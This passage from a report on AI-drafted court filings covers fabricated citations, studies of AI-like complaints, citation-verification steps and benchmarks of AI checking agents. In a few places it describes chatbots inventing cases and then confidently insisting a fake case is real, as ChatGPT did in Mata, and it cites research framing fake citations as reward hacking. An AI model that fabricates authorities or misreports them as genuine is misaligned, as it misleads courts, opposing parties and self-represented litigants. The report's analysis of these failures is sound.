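| Judgments that the plaintiff won | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The flagged complaints cited more law, yet courts dismissed more of them. The difference in wins is too small to draw a conclusion from, because the flagged group had only 47 clear judgments.

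AI may not have caused the extra dismissals. Some of the flagged complaints were surely written by people, because a few complaints passed the threshold even before ChatGPT existed. People with weak claims may also be more likely to use a chatbot. Timing could explain part of the gap too. The flagged share grew each year, so flagged cases are more recent on average. A recent case can count as closed only if it ended quickly, as many dismissed cases do. Even so, a reviewer has no reason to treat a large number of citations as a sign of a good argument.

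Pseudolaw shows that weak human work does not always look weak. It consists of false legal theories that borrow the language and rituals of law, such as those in the Canadian divorce case *Meads v. Meads* (2012). UniSA (2025), a University of South Australia news release, gives Australian examples, including the claims that a court has no authority because it displays the wrong coat of arms and that a "natural person" is immune from legal obligations. Judges recognise such theories at once, but the documents can look authentic to people without legal training. Joe McIntyre, the law professor whose research the release describes, says that pseudolaw "mistakes the form of legal argument for its substance", which also fairly describes a fluent but unsound AI argument.

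Pseudolaw now also reaches courts through chatbots. McIntyre says litigants increasingly use language models to write documents and even to answer judges during hearings, and warns that combining pseudolaw with AI could "turbocharge" misinformation in court. UniSA does not report how many pseudolaw filings were written with AI. If a chatbot restated one of these theories in ordinary legal prose, it would remove the strange vocabulary that could have helped a reviewer recognise it.

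### Who files the errors

People without lawyers account for most of the recorded cases. According to National Magazine, Canadian courts and tribunals flagged at least 249 fictitious citations in 138 decisions between January 2024 and 13 April 2026, and in 113 of those decisions (82%) the person responsible had no lawyer. The share is lower in Charlotin's worldwide database. 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System* reports that 804 of the 1,353 cases then in the database (59%) involved people without lawyers.

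These shares do not show that people without lawyers make more errors per filing, because the lists contain only errors that somebody caught. Litigants without lawyers often face opposing lawyers who look up the citations, so courts may catch more of these litigants' errors. Many lawyers probably also correct a chatbot's mistakes before filing, so those mistakes never reach the lists.

Lawyers who file AI errors mostly work alone or in small firms. Pfefferkorn took the American cases in Charlotin's database up to 7 October 2025, kept the 114 in which a lawyer's filing contained errors that AI had caused or was suspected of causing, and looked up each lawyer's firm. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, 50% were solo practices and another 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers. The plaintiff's side was responsible in 56% of the cases and the defendant's in 31%.

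The American legal profession consists largely of solo and small practices, so they would supply many of the cases even if every lawyer were equally careful. The list also includes big firms, two of them with more than 1,000 lawyers. Six of the cases involved AI tools from Westlaw, so neither a firm's size nor its use of a specialised legal product is a reason to skip a check.

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied filings as a whole and did not look for errors. They used records of more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases, and 46 million entries from court dockets, the official lists of what happens in each case. The share of cases with a self-represented party had stayed near 11% for almost two decades but reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs, and it was concentrated in types of case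 where self-representation was already common, such as civil rights and foreclosure. The share hardly moved in patent, insurance and other cases where it had been rare.

Cases also produced more documents. By the second quarter of 2025, a case with a self-represented party had 23.3 docket entries in its first 180 days, up from 16.9 before ChatGPT. The number also rose in cases with lawyers on both sides, from 18.2 to 22.5.

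Case outcomes changed little. To avoid the timing problem in the dismissal figures above, Shah and Levy compared only cases that had at least 180 days to finish. Among self-represented cases that ended within that time, dismissals by a judge rose from about 60% to 63%, settlements rose from 20% to 23%, and clear losses fell from 19% to 13%. Clear wins stayed below 1%.

These figures are compatible with a higher dismissal rate for AI-like complaints. If about a sixth of complaints are AI-like and courts dismiss them 7.5 percentage points more often, the overall dismissal rate rises by little more than one percentage point.

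Shah and Levy do not claim to prove that AI caused the growth. Their most direct evidence of AI use comes from a commercial text detector. They ran it on 200 complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026, some filed by lawyers and some by self-represented people. It flagged 1 of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The flagged share rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that household debt and reduced federal enforcement of consumer and civil rights law could also have sent more people to court without lawyers. It adds that the benchmark Shah and Levy cite for the detector's accuracy did not cover legal text. The economic objection is serious because people in debt are also the most likely to be in the "simple" types of case. The objection to the detector is weaker because the 800 older complaints tested it on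 legal text and produced one false alarm. However, those complaints do not show how much AI text the detector misses, and few came from people without lawyers, whose style may differ.

These studies show that courts now receive far more text from people who cannot easily check it. None of them measured how often an AI-drafted filing contains an error.

### One error in many filings

Human filers sometimes make the same errors as one another. In the 2014 tax test, four preparers at different offices overstated the waitress's refund by exactly $654 because they left out her cash tips. Three others overstated it by $3,718 because they left out the tips and also claimed the child who did not live with her. People who use pseudolaw also repeat the same errors, which spread through websites that promise legal loopholes.

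A popular chatbot could spread an error much further. Of the 34 lawyers' cases Pfefferkorn examined in which the court record named an AI tool, 18 involved ChatGPT. If one widely used model confuses the everyday and legal meanings of "home", employees across the country can receive the same unsound argument for deducting their commute. Nobody has measured how often this happens. Shah and Levy suggest future work on whether shared tools are making cases more alike.

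Experiments that compare models with judges give some reason to expect uniform answers from models. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) repeated an experiment that other researchers had run with 31 US federal judges, this time using OpenAI's GPT-4o. The task was to decide a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. Its four versions varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students in the original experiment had decided in much the same way, whereas sympathy had influenced the judges. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting the model to decide more like a judge, and none worked.

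University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* summarises an April 2026 lecture in which Posner described a further experiment. Human judges and AI models had to decide which jurisdiction's law should apply to a dispute. The judges disagreed with one another and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes.

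So on some well-defined problems, models make fewer errors than judges. But both experiments mainly test how a decision-maker applies rules to given facts, whereas the lawyers in *Mata* first needed to find the rules. GPT-4o is also an old model now, and newer ones may weigh sympathy differently.

Posner thinks the models' strictness may be a weakness, since law students decide the same way and few people would want students as judges. This matters for predicting rulings because a party can meet every term of a statute and still lose, as the taxpayer did in *Gregory v. Helvering*. The war crimes experiment tested sympathy and precedent, not the purpose of a statute, so it cannot show that a model would have got *Gregory* wrong. It does suggest that a model's confident reading of the rules may leave out considerations that influence a human judge.

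When two lawyers disagree about a question, the client learns that it is difficult. Reviewers lose this warning when a model answers consistently, because two people who ask it the same question may get the same wrong answer and may take the agreement as confirmation.

### Challenging an error

A person who has made an honest mistake can often show where it came from, as the lawyer in *Gittemeier* eventually did, but a fabricated citation has no source. A chatbot may instead repeat that the case is real, as ChatGPT did with *Varghese*, or respond with an apology and another equally confident citation. National Magazine describes the second response as typical of AI tools but cites no test. A model that can search a legal database may well do better.

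Human filers do not always correct themselves either. One tax preparer in the 2014 test asked the investigator how often the waitress's older child stayed with her and learned it was only at weekends. After talking to the office manager, the preparer still wrongly told her that she could claim the child if nobody else did.

In *Lothamer Tax Resolution v. Kimmel*, a federal case in Michigan, the court never established whether a person or a chatbot had produced the citation errors in the defendant's filings. The Volokh Conspiracy's *$2900 in Sanctions for AI Hallucinations in Filings by Self-Represented Litigant* reprints much of the ruling. In August 2025, Chief Judge Hala Jarbou noticed that a filing by Paul Kimmel, who was representing himself, contained the kind of faulty citations that AI typically produces, and she warned him to verify his citations. By November he had cited dozens more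 fake or misrepresented cases, and she ordered him to explain himself.

Kimmel blamed the errors on editing mistakes and on quoting from summaries instead of the decisions. He did not identify the summaries, and his explanations would not have covered most of the errors anyway. His reply to the court contained more misleading citations.

Jarbou did not believe Kimmel's denial that AI was responsible, but she wrote that the court "need not make any finding" on this. Federal Rule 11 requires people to make a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law before signing a filing, and the number of false citations showed that Kimmel had not done so. She added that if he had invented the cases himself, that would suggest he meant to mislead, which is more serious than carelessly filing a chatbot's text. She fined him $100 for each of 29 false citations and said the rate would double if he continued.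 She did not consider formatting mistakes or the occasional accidental misquotation grounds for a penalty.

Other courts have also left open whether AI produced the fictitious cases cited to them. All 138 Canadian decisions involved such cases. The court found or presumed that AI had produced them in 102 of the decisions and did neither in the other 36.

### Choosing checks

A reviewer can follow Jarbou's example and check a filing without determining whether a person or an AI wrote it. Text detectors and lists of typical AI words give uncertain results, and knowing who wrote the filing would not establish whether a cited case exists or a step in the reasoning follows. Authorship matters mainly for assigning blame and finding other filings with the same fault.

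Reviewers have to change their practice of reading a few passages closely and trusting the rest if those hold up. Spot checks work best when errors are numerous or weak passages stand out, and a polished text may meet neither condition. Suppose a brief has 30 citations and two are fabricated. A reviewer who looks up five at random will miss both about 69% of the time. Looking up all 30 takes longer but finds both.

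The second opinion should come from an independent source. Asking a chatbot to confirm its own citation failed in *Mata*, and another session with the same model may repeat the error. A colleague with the same habits can also be a poor check, as in the tax offices. A copy of the decision from the court or an official database is better evidence than any explanation from a person or a model.

The tax tests also show that searching legal authorities is no substitute for checking the facts. The preparers made the largest refund errors by leaving out income and by ignoring, or never asking about, a child's living arrangements. A chatbot likewise has only the facts its user supplies, unless it asks for more. The reviewer should therefore compare the facts in the argument with the client's records, and ask the client about any fact that could determine whether an exception applies.

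When a reviewer finds an error, it is worth searching for the same one elsewhere. If a firm's AI tool has misread a tax provision for one client, the firm should reopen every return on which the tool applied that provision.

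## Checking that a cited authority exists, is quoted correctly and is still in force

According to UNC Law Library, the Florida Supreme Court changed the state's court rules in late May 2026 so that filings must include verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Courts also expect lawyers to check the other side's citations. Black's *Fighting Hallucinations* reports that a New York appeals judge in *Landberg v. City of New York* criticised a lawyer for not telling the court about the other side's false citations.

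A reviewer can check citations in five steps: extract every citation, look each one up, compare the case name with the reference, find the quotation on the cited page, and consult a citator to see whether the authority is still in force. These steps don't establish whether the authority supports the claim.

### Extracting citations and looking them up

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), a Princeton University study, gives the example citation *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993). The decision starts on page 762 of volume 997, and the relevant passage is on page 767. Any part of a citation can be wrong while the others are right.

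Because citations follow a fixed form, software can pick them out of a text. Free Law Project, the nonprofit behind CourtListener, has a free tool that does this and matches each citation to a decision. It accepts about fifty pages at a time, according to its launch announcement, *Citation Lookup API* (2024). Its database has grown from nearly 10 million citations at launch to the 18.1 million listed in Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API*. The tool covers only case law and doesn't check the page number given for a specific passage, so a reviewer has to check statutes, agency rulings and page references in other ways.

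Finding a decision at the cited reference proves only that some decision has that reference. One ChatGPT model in the Princeton study cited *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, 995 F.2d 348, but the decision at that reference is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* The reviewer therefore has to compare the names, and should also compare the court and the year.

A failed lookup is harder to interpret. The case may be fabricated, it may be missing from the database, or the filer may have mistyped a digit. A human-written brief in *Abbey v. United States* cited a real case at 216 F.3d 659 instead of 276 F.3d 659. Searching by case name would have resolved this. When CourtListener cannot match a legal citation, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) sensibly records it as "unverifiable" rather than fabricated.

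### Quotations and page numbers

To check a quotation, the reviewer opens the decision and searches for the words. An exact search can fail on a legitimate quotation, because lawyers mark small changes with brackets and omissions with dots. Searching for a distinctive phrase and then comparing the whole sentence works better. The words may come from a dissent or from a summary of one side's argument, so finding them does not show that the court agreed with them.

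Page numbers are harder to check for free, because the official numbering comes from commercially published reports and free copies of a decision sometimes leave it out. In one of the Princeton tests, a checking agent found the right Supreme Court decision, *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter*, but its copy had no page markers, so the agent correctly recorded the page reference as undecided.

### Citators

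The last stage is to check in a citator whether the decision is still good law. The best known citators are Shepard's, from LexisNexis, and KeyCite, from Westlaw. Gao (2025), in *Building a Citator with AI, A Progress Report*, writes that citators are expensive because American courts issue thousands of decisions a day and the large legal publishers employ many lawyers to analyse them.

CourtListener does not record whether a decision is still good law, so a reviewer cannot use it for this check. Free Law Project is using language models to build an open citator. Gao writes in *Semantic Search Is Now on CourtListener* that preparation of the citator's data is nearly finished.

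A citator's warning can concern a different part of the decision from the one cited, because a later court may reject one holding and leave the others intact. The reviewer has to read the later ruling to find out whether the warning applies to the cited part. The legal software company Filevine now sells a citator that checks individual holdings. A lawyer highlights a passage, and the software looks for later decisions that undercut its holding, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine takes on Shepards and KeyCite* (2026).

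The absence of a warning is not conclusive either, because a statute can override a decision that no court has overturned, as section 67 did with the deduction in *Primuth*. For a statute, the reviewer needs the text in force on the relevant date, because looking up section 67(g) would succeed whichever year's text the filer meant.

### False citations from newer models

To test whether better models make these checks unnecessary, Liu and colleagues collected court filings that contained false citations and reconstructed prompts that could have produced them. They put 92 of these prompts to eight ChatGPT models, from late 2023 to late 2025, and checked the resulting citations, about 8,000 in all, in CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or if the name and the reference belonged to different cases.

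The share of false citations fell from about 25% for the GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for the GPT-4o models of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and the cases were less well known. Other courts had typically cited GPT-3.5's cases more than 500 times each, compared with as few as 105 times for one version of GPT-4o. Obscure cases take longer to verify and are more often missing from free databases.

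Each of the eight models was the default for free ChatGPT users when it was current, so the experiment provides little evidence about paid legal tools. GPT-5.1 is also now a year old, and the prompts came from situations where an AI system had already failed. Still, the rise from 1.23% to 6.57% is a good reason not to assume that a newer model needs less checking.

Liu and colleagues also write that the number of filings with false citations is growing steadily, but their graph shows a running total, which cannot fall. Charlotin's quarterly counts suggest that new cases appeared more slowly in 2026.

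### An AI agent that checks citations

The main part of the Princeton study tests whether AI can find the errors. The researchers took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and inserted errors into half of them. They added 300 summaries of decisions that language models had written for an earlier study. They checked these summaries in Westlaw and found only 42 correct. The full benchmark of 1,300 entries contains 4,499 citations, and 1,107 of them have an error. The researchers tested the checkers on 390 entries.

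Their checking agent is a language model with access to CourtListener and web search. It keeps a written record in which it marks each citation, quotation and claimed holding in the excerpt as correct, hallucinated or pending. After every action, such as looking up a reference or searching a decision for a phrase, the agent updates the record and chooses its next action. It can take up to 30 steps per excerpt. The researchers also tried an agent without such a record, but it lost track of its decisions when the checks grew long.

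The agent, using GPT-5 as its model, found 84.4% of the errors (its recall), while GPT-5 without tools found 58.2%. The agent's precision was only 40.8%, so about six in ten warnings were false alarms. That is roughly one false alarm per excerpt, and the median excerpt has two citations.

The researchers also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.8 with similar database access. It was much more cautious, with a precision of 76.1% and a recall of 62.8%. The table shows the share of each kind of error that each agent found.

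| Error | Example from the study | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent citation | 133 S. Ct. 1017 becomes 446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183 | 100% | 93.5% |
| Name and reference do not match | *Cinel v. Connick*, 15 F.3d 1338, becomes *Boone v. Vinson*, 15 F.3d 1338 | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page | Page 514 becomes page 511 | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Altered quotation | "falls within those carve-outs" becomes "resides within those exclusions" | 95.2% | 71.7% |
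| Misstated holding | "These rules" becomes "any private policies" | 83.2% | 66.4% |

The comparison between the two agents is approximate because Claude Code's percentages fit the error counts of an earlier version of the test set. Claude Code's result for wrong pages looks implausibly low but is consistent with its overall recall.

The perfect score on nonexistent citations is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers made sure these citations were false by using names of court reports that do not exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th". Chatbots usually invent a case in a real series, as ChatGPT did with *Varghese*, and a checker cannot recognise such a citation as false from the series name alone. None of the five error types covers decisions that a later court has overruled, so the study does not test the citator stage.

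The figures also changed between versions of the paper. In the first, from May 2026, Liu and colleagues reported a recall of 82.8% and a precision of 47.6% for the GPT-5 agent, and a recall of 63.1% without tools. The agent found only 18.2% of wrong page references. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson's blog post about those results, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, attributed the low page score to missing page numbers in free databases, not to the model. The newer results weaken this explanation, because GPT-5 now finds more than half of the wrong pages with free sources, and only about 20% of the decisions that the agents retrieved lacked page numbers or usable text.

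GPT-5 missed many of the remaining errors because it ran out of steps. It reached the limit of 30 on 29.5% of the excerpts, and about 37% of the errors it missed were still unchecked at that point. It wasted some steps by repeating an identical citation lookup in about 40% of the excerpts. Another 31% of the misses had simpler causes, such as stopping early or giving the answer in the wrong format. These problems would probably be worse on whole briefs, because no excerpt had more than 17 different citations, whereas the longest brief the researchers collected had over 1,000.

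Some apparent false alarms turned out to be correct. The researchers list 17 mistakes in the original human-written briefs, including misspelled case names, a wrong volume number and a quotation with "jurisdiction over all" where the court wrote "jurisdiction of all". They corrected their answer key accordingly.

### Correct citations missing from the database

The test set contained 132 correct citations that CourtListener's lookup could not find. Most such citations use numbers that Westlaw or LexisNexis assign to decisions outside the printed reports. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 87 of the 132 as errors, apparently because it took absence from the database as evidence of fabrication. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 33, confirmed another 40 through other sources and left 33 undecided.

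In one example, the lookup failed for *Walters v. Benedict College*, 2006 WL 644442, so the GPT-5 agent searched the web. It found a federal court document that cited the same case with the same number and accepted the citation as genuine. Such a match is reasonable evidence if the other document predates AI drafting, but weaker if the document is recent, because it may repeat a fabricated citation.

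Claude Code had the lowest rate of false alarms on missing citations, at 10.9%. It often looked for the decision itself instead of its Westlaw number. Finding the decision confirms the content of the case, but the number could still be wrong.

Cases missing from the database explain only a small part of GPT-5's several hundred false alarms. A better database would help weaker models more than GPT-5.

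### A database gap mistaken for fabrication

Research on Ukrainian law shows how badly an incomplete database can mislead. Ukrainian courts mainly cite articles of legislation, and Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding*, proposed to check a model's citations against a graph that links court decisions to the articles they cite. The paper names three types of error: invented provisions, repealed provisions, and provisions from the wrong jurisdiction. Its score for an answer is

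citations found in the graph ÷ all citations in the answer.

*Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (Ovcharov, 2026) withdraws the conclusion of its first version, which reported that 13% to 21% of the citations from five AI systems were hallucinated. The first version checked citations against a graph of about 467,000 citation records. A later graph, built from the same national register, contained 331 million. When the same answers from four of the systems were checked against the larger graph, their apparent error rates fell from between 15% and 21% to between 0.1% and 1.1%. The ranking of the systems also changed, though the differences between them were never statistically significant. Ovcharov excluded the fifth system from the comparison because it retrieves from the same court decisions as the graph.

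The effect follows from a simple formula. If a database keeps a random share p of all citation records, an article that courts have cited k times appears in it with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p is 0.15%, close to the original graph's share, an article with 1,000 citations has a 78% chance of appearing, and one with 10 citations has a 1.5% chance. A model that cites a genuine but rarely cited article will look as if it invented the article.

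Ovcharov compared the flagged citations with a separate register of legislation. The small graph flagged 54 different citations in the fifth system's answers, and all were real. The large graph flagged only four in all. Two were certainly fabricated, because they cited articles 393 and 1522 of codes that end at articles 193 and 1308. The third was a real article that no court in the graph had cited. The fourth may have been a repealed article, but Ovcharov could not tell.

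A match can also mislead. Software extracted the large graph, which includes some articles of the Ukrainian constitution numbered above 161, although the constitution ends at Article 161. The paper defines tests for whether a provision is relevant and whether it was in force at the time, but Ovcharov did not run them, so the published scores measure only whether an article is in the graph.

The paper also describes a way to train models without human graders. Software takes a citation from a real decision and produces two versions of a short text, one with the correct citation and one with a corrupted one. The corrupted citation may give a different article of the same code, an article of an unrelated code, or an impossible article number between 9000 and 9999. A training method called direct preference optimisation then adjusts the model to make the correct version more probable relative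 to the corrupted one.

The first version claimed that a trained model could tell correct from corrupted citations with 98.5% accuracy. The revision retracts this number, stating that "No run with those settings exists", and reports 99.7% for a smaller model. Both figures measure how often the model prefers the correct text in a pair. The paired texts come from fixed templates and differ only in the citation, so a model can reject an article number in the 9000s without any legal knowledge. Neither figure shows that the trained model would cite fewer false provisions when answering legal questions.

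### Unequal access to the law

American court decisions are in the public domain, but no free service has all of them. PACER, the official system for federal court records, charges by the page, and commercial providers may bill up to $100 for a single search. CourtListener's lookup could not find 2,854, or about 10%, of 27,949 different citations that Liu and colleagues extracted from federal appeal briefs. A large firm can check those in Westlaw or LexisNexis, but a person without a lawyer often cannot, even though a court may penalise either for the same false citation.

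Canada comes much closer to free access. CanLII, a nonprofit funded by the country's law societies, publishes decisions from every Canadian jurisdiction, with generally complete coverage since 2001. In *O.K. v Southern Ontario Secondary Schools Association* (2025), an Ontario tribunal wrote that verifying a case takes only "a simple search on CanLII". Fictitious citations still reach Canadian courts when nobody runs that search before filing.

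CanLII is also less open to software than to people. Liu and colleagues found that it did not let AI agents use its database. CanLII sued the AI company Caseway for allegedly downloading its content in bulk, and the two later settled on confidential terms, according to Canadian Lawyer's *CanLII settles copyright infringement suit with AI legal assistant Caseway AI*. CanLII's own AI search tool allows ten searches and four relevance analyses a day.

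National Magazine's *AI tools for case law research keep getting better* recommends an alternative from the university project A2AJ, which connects a free database of Canadian law to ChatGPT or Claude. The database has every Supreme Court of Canada decision since 1877 but still lacks many decisions of other courts, so, as in the Ukrainian study, a failed search is weak evidence that a case doesn't exist.

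The American counterpart is the CourtListener connector, which has been open to Claude and other AI agents since May 2026 (O'Diah, 2026, *CourtListener is now available inside Claude*). A person without a lawyer can now ask a chatbot to check a filing against real records, but the chatbot still can't access cases missing from CourtListener or use a citator.

### Commercial citation checkers

Many companies now sell automated checks. Black lists products that work inside Microsoft Word, such as Clearbrief and BriefCatch RealityCheck, and websites where users upload a document. Some are free, and one costs $19.99 per document. Filevine's new checker looks for altered quotations and misrepresented authority as well as nonexistent cases.

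Buyers should ask which database a product uses. LawDroid's checker relies on public sources such as CourtListener, so it may not be able to confirm decisions that only commercial services hold. Clearbrief matches Westlaw numbers to cases from LexisNexis and two other collections, according to LawNext's *Clearbrief launches cite check report* (2025). If Clearbrief cannot display a case, the user can upload a copy.

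No independent test of these checkers' accuracy appears to have been published. Magesh and colleagues tested research tools, not citation checkers, and LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) calls it foolish to cite those old results against vendors now. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with a newer tool, Westlaw's CoCounsel, though a single case can't establish an error rate.

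A firm can run its own test of a citation checker before buying it. The Princeton benchmark is public, and its creators suggest using it to audit such products. The firm could also insert known errors into an old brief, including a citation to an overruled case, which the benchmark lacks. The brief should contain some correct citations that only Westlaw or LexisNexis can confirm, because a checker that flags everything it cannot find will catch every fabricated case but also raise many false alarms.

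## Checking that the authority supports the claim

In *An v. Archblock*, a party cited a real decision, *Terramar*, in a dispute about discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must hand over evidence. The Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) found that *Terramar* concerned a motion to dismiss and did not involve discovery. Somebody had to read the decision to find the mistake, because a lookup would only have confirmed that *Terramar* exists.

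Once a reviewer has the decision, they check whether it supports the claim, contradicts it or does not address it. In the last two cases, the citation is unsupported.

Citations are hardest to check when the decision doesn't address the claim at all. A reader can show that a decision supports or contradicts a claim by pointing to a passage, but has to read the whole decision to show that it does neither. The decision often shares the claim's topic and vocabulary, so a related passage is easily mistaken for support. The claim may also be good law that another court established, and a reader who knows this may not check whether the cited decision supports it.

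An authority may not support a claim even when it contains a matching passage. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), a position paper, argues that support also depends on the jurisdiction, the date, the forum and the stage of the proceedings. For example, the wording of a ruling on a motion to dismiss may fit a discovery dispute exactly, but the ruling may still not govern that dispute.

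### The PARCEL benchmark

Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, tested how well language models check that a decision supports a claim when they have the full decision in front of them. Their benchmark, PARCEL, consists of explanatory parentheticals, the short descriptions that lawyers put in brackets after a citation, such as "(holding that the crime of making a terroristic threat is a bail-qualifying offense)". A busy judge may read the parenthetical without opening the case.

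To capture the style of real parentheticals, the researchers had Google's Gemini 3 Flash extract more than 700 from 85 briefs filed in the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court. They removed direct quotations and simple factual summaries, and kept 180 as examples. A model then wrote up to ten true parentheticals for each of 85 decisions from 2024 and 2025, producing 849 supported claims.

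The model wrote the false claims by altering true ones. It had the whole decision when it made each change, so the false claims stay on topic and keep the judge's vocabulary. The finished set has 3,396 claims, of which about 1,698 are contradicted, 849 supported and 849 absent. The table shows the seven kinds of change and how often the weakest and strongest of seven models answered correctly.

| Change to the claim | Example | Right answer | Accuracy, weakest to strongest model |
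|---|---|---|---|
| Swap a name | One judge, co-defendant or statute for another in the same decision | Contradicted | 80–98% |
| Reverse the outcome | "Affirmed" becomes "reversed" | Contradicted | 91–99% |
| Change a condition | "Admissible if" becomes "admissible regardless of" | Contradicted | 93–100% |
| Swap majority and dissent | The claim credits the majority's holding to the dissent | Contradicted | 77–98% |
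| Add a precedent | A relevant case that the decision never cites | Absent | 24–95% |
| Add a detail | A filing date or length of sentence that the decision omits | Absent | 45–97% |
| Add an argument | The court "declined to address" a defence that the decision never mentions | Absent | 66–93% |

Each model received one decision and one claim, without worked examples, and had to choose one of the three answers. Six of the seven models were right on at least 90% of the claims, and the best reached 97%.

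### The false entailment rate

For a reviewer, the worst mistake is to accept a bad citation. Demir and Canbaz measure this with the false entailment rate:

false claims that the model marks as supported ÷ all false claims.

On average, the models passed 4.3% of the contradicted claims (about 73 of 1,698) and 15.4% of the absent ones (about 131 of 849). Overall, they passed about 204 of the 2,547 false claims, or 8%. Absent claims made up nearly two-thirds of the false claims the models passed, though they were only a third of all false claims.

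| Model | Accuracy | Contradicted claims passed as supported | Absent claims passed as supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 97% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 95% | 2.4% | 8.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 94% | 1.2% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 93% | 3.0% | 12.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 9.1% | 11.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 90% | 6.7% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 4.4% | 48.8% |

Llama 3.3, the weakest model, accounts for much of the gap. Without it, the average for absent claims falls from 15.4% to 9.9%, while the average for contradicted claims stays at 4.3%. For Gemini 3 Flash the two rates are almost equal, which suggests that absent claims won't necessarily remain harder than contradicted ones as models improve. But Gemini 3 Flash also helped build the dataset, which may have given it an advantage.

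The models marked only 2.2% of the supported claims as contradicted or absent. Even this low rate matters in practice because most citations in a real brief are good. Suppose a firm checks 1,000 claims, of which 50 cite a decision that doesn't address the point. A model with the average rates would flag 42 of the 50. It would also flag about 21 of the 950 good claims, so a third of its warnings would be wrong. The Princeton agent's warnings were wrong more often, but it also had to find the decisions.

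### Dissents and background knowledge

Among the contradicted claims, the models had the most trouble with those that swapped the majority and the dissent. A dissent, in which a judge explains why they disagree with the result, may state a rule that the court rejected. Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b were right on only 77% of these claims. They were also Gemini 3 Flash's weakest category, at 86%. GLM-4.7 reached 98%, so models can learn to track who wrote what. A human reviewer should note who wrote the passage as well as its page number.

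Demir and Canbaz also count it as an error when a model relies on its general legal knowledge instead of the text. One decision upheld a conviction under section 600(2)(a) of New York's Vehicle and Traffic Law. The claim described the case as an appeal from a conviction for "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The section does cover that offence, but the decision gives only the section number. Many models still marked the claim as supported.

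A practising lawyer would probably accept that description, and anyone can confirm it by reading the statute. The habit does more harm when the background knowledge is a general principle and the question is whether a particular court adopted it. The model may rely on the principle to approve the citation, and the filer then tells a judge that a court decided something it never considered.

### Using more than one checker

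The models mostly made different mistakes. Of all the claims, 290 (8.5%) were misjudged by at least three models, but only 27 by six or more and only 8 by all seven. Demir and Canbaz therefore suggest combining several models, for example by majority vote.

Their figures suggest that a majority vote is not the best way to combine the models' answers. On 158 claims, at least four of the seven models were wrong, so the right answer could not win a majority. A vote would have been right on about 95% of claims, slightly less than Gemini 3 Flash alone, because the weaker models' votes count as much as the stronger models' votes.

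Disagreement is more useful as a warning. Suppose a reviewer leaves out Llama 3.3 and reads the decision whenever any of the other six models flags the claim as doubtful. A false claim then gets through only if none of the six flags it. That happens for at most 27 claims, about 1% of the false ones, whereas Gemini 3 Flash alone let through 3.5%. This improvement depends on using models that differ. At most about 5% of the good claims would raise a false alarm.

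### Limits of the benchmark

A language model wrote the claims in PARCEL, and the label of each false claim follows from the kind of change the model had to make. Some labels are debatable. For example, if a decision never mentions a defence, a reader could reasonably say it is true that the court "declined to address" it. The claims also lack the vagueness of real ones, which may combine two rulings or overstate a holding only slightly.

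All the decisions come from one court. The researchers left out very short decisions and those whose descriptions of violence triggered the models' safety filters, so some criminal cases are missing. Newer models have since replaced the seven tested and may well do better.

The biggest limit is that every model received the right decision. A lawyer who asks a research tool a question does not yet have the decision, so the tool has to find the authority, read it and describe it correctly. It can fail at any of these steps.

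### Tests of legal research tools

The best-known test of such tools is still the older one by Magesh and colleagues, which found error rates of 17% to 33%. The errors included wrong statements of law and statements that their cited sources did not support. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes the test as preregistered, meaning that the researchers fixed their plan before they saw the results, and notes that vendors had marketed some of the tools as free of hallucinations.

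In July 2025, the evaluation company Vals AI put 200 American legal research questions to three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), to ChatGPT, and to lawyers working without generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had produced them. According to Vals AI's *VLAIR*, the legal products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%. The legal products scored an average of 6 points higher than ChatGPT for the quality of their sources. When ChatGPT could not find a judgment, it sometimes said so and then answered from general knowledge.

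All four products outscored the lawyers, partly because the lawyers wrote shorter answers that omitted some expected points. The scores allow partial credit, so an accuracy of 80% does not mean that 20% of answers contained an error, and the figure is not directly comparable with the range from Magesh and colleagues. The largest vendors are also missing. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part but did not want its results made public.

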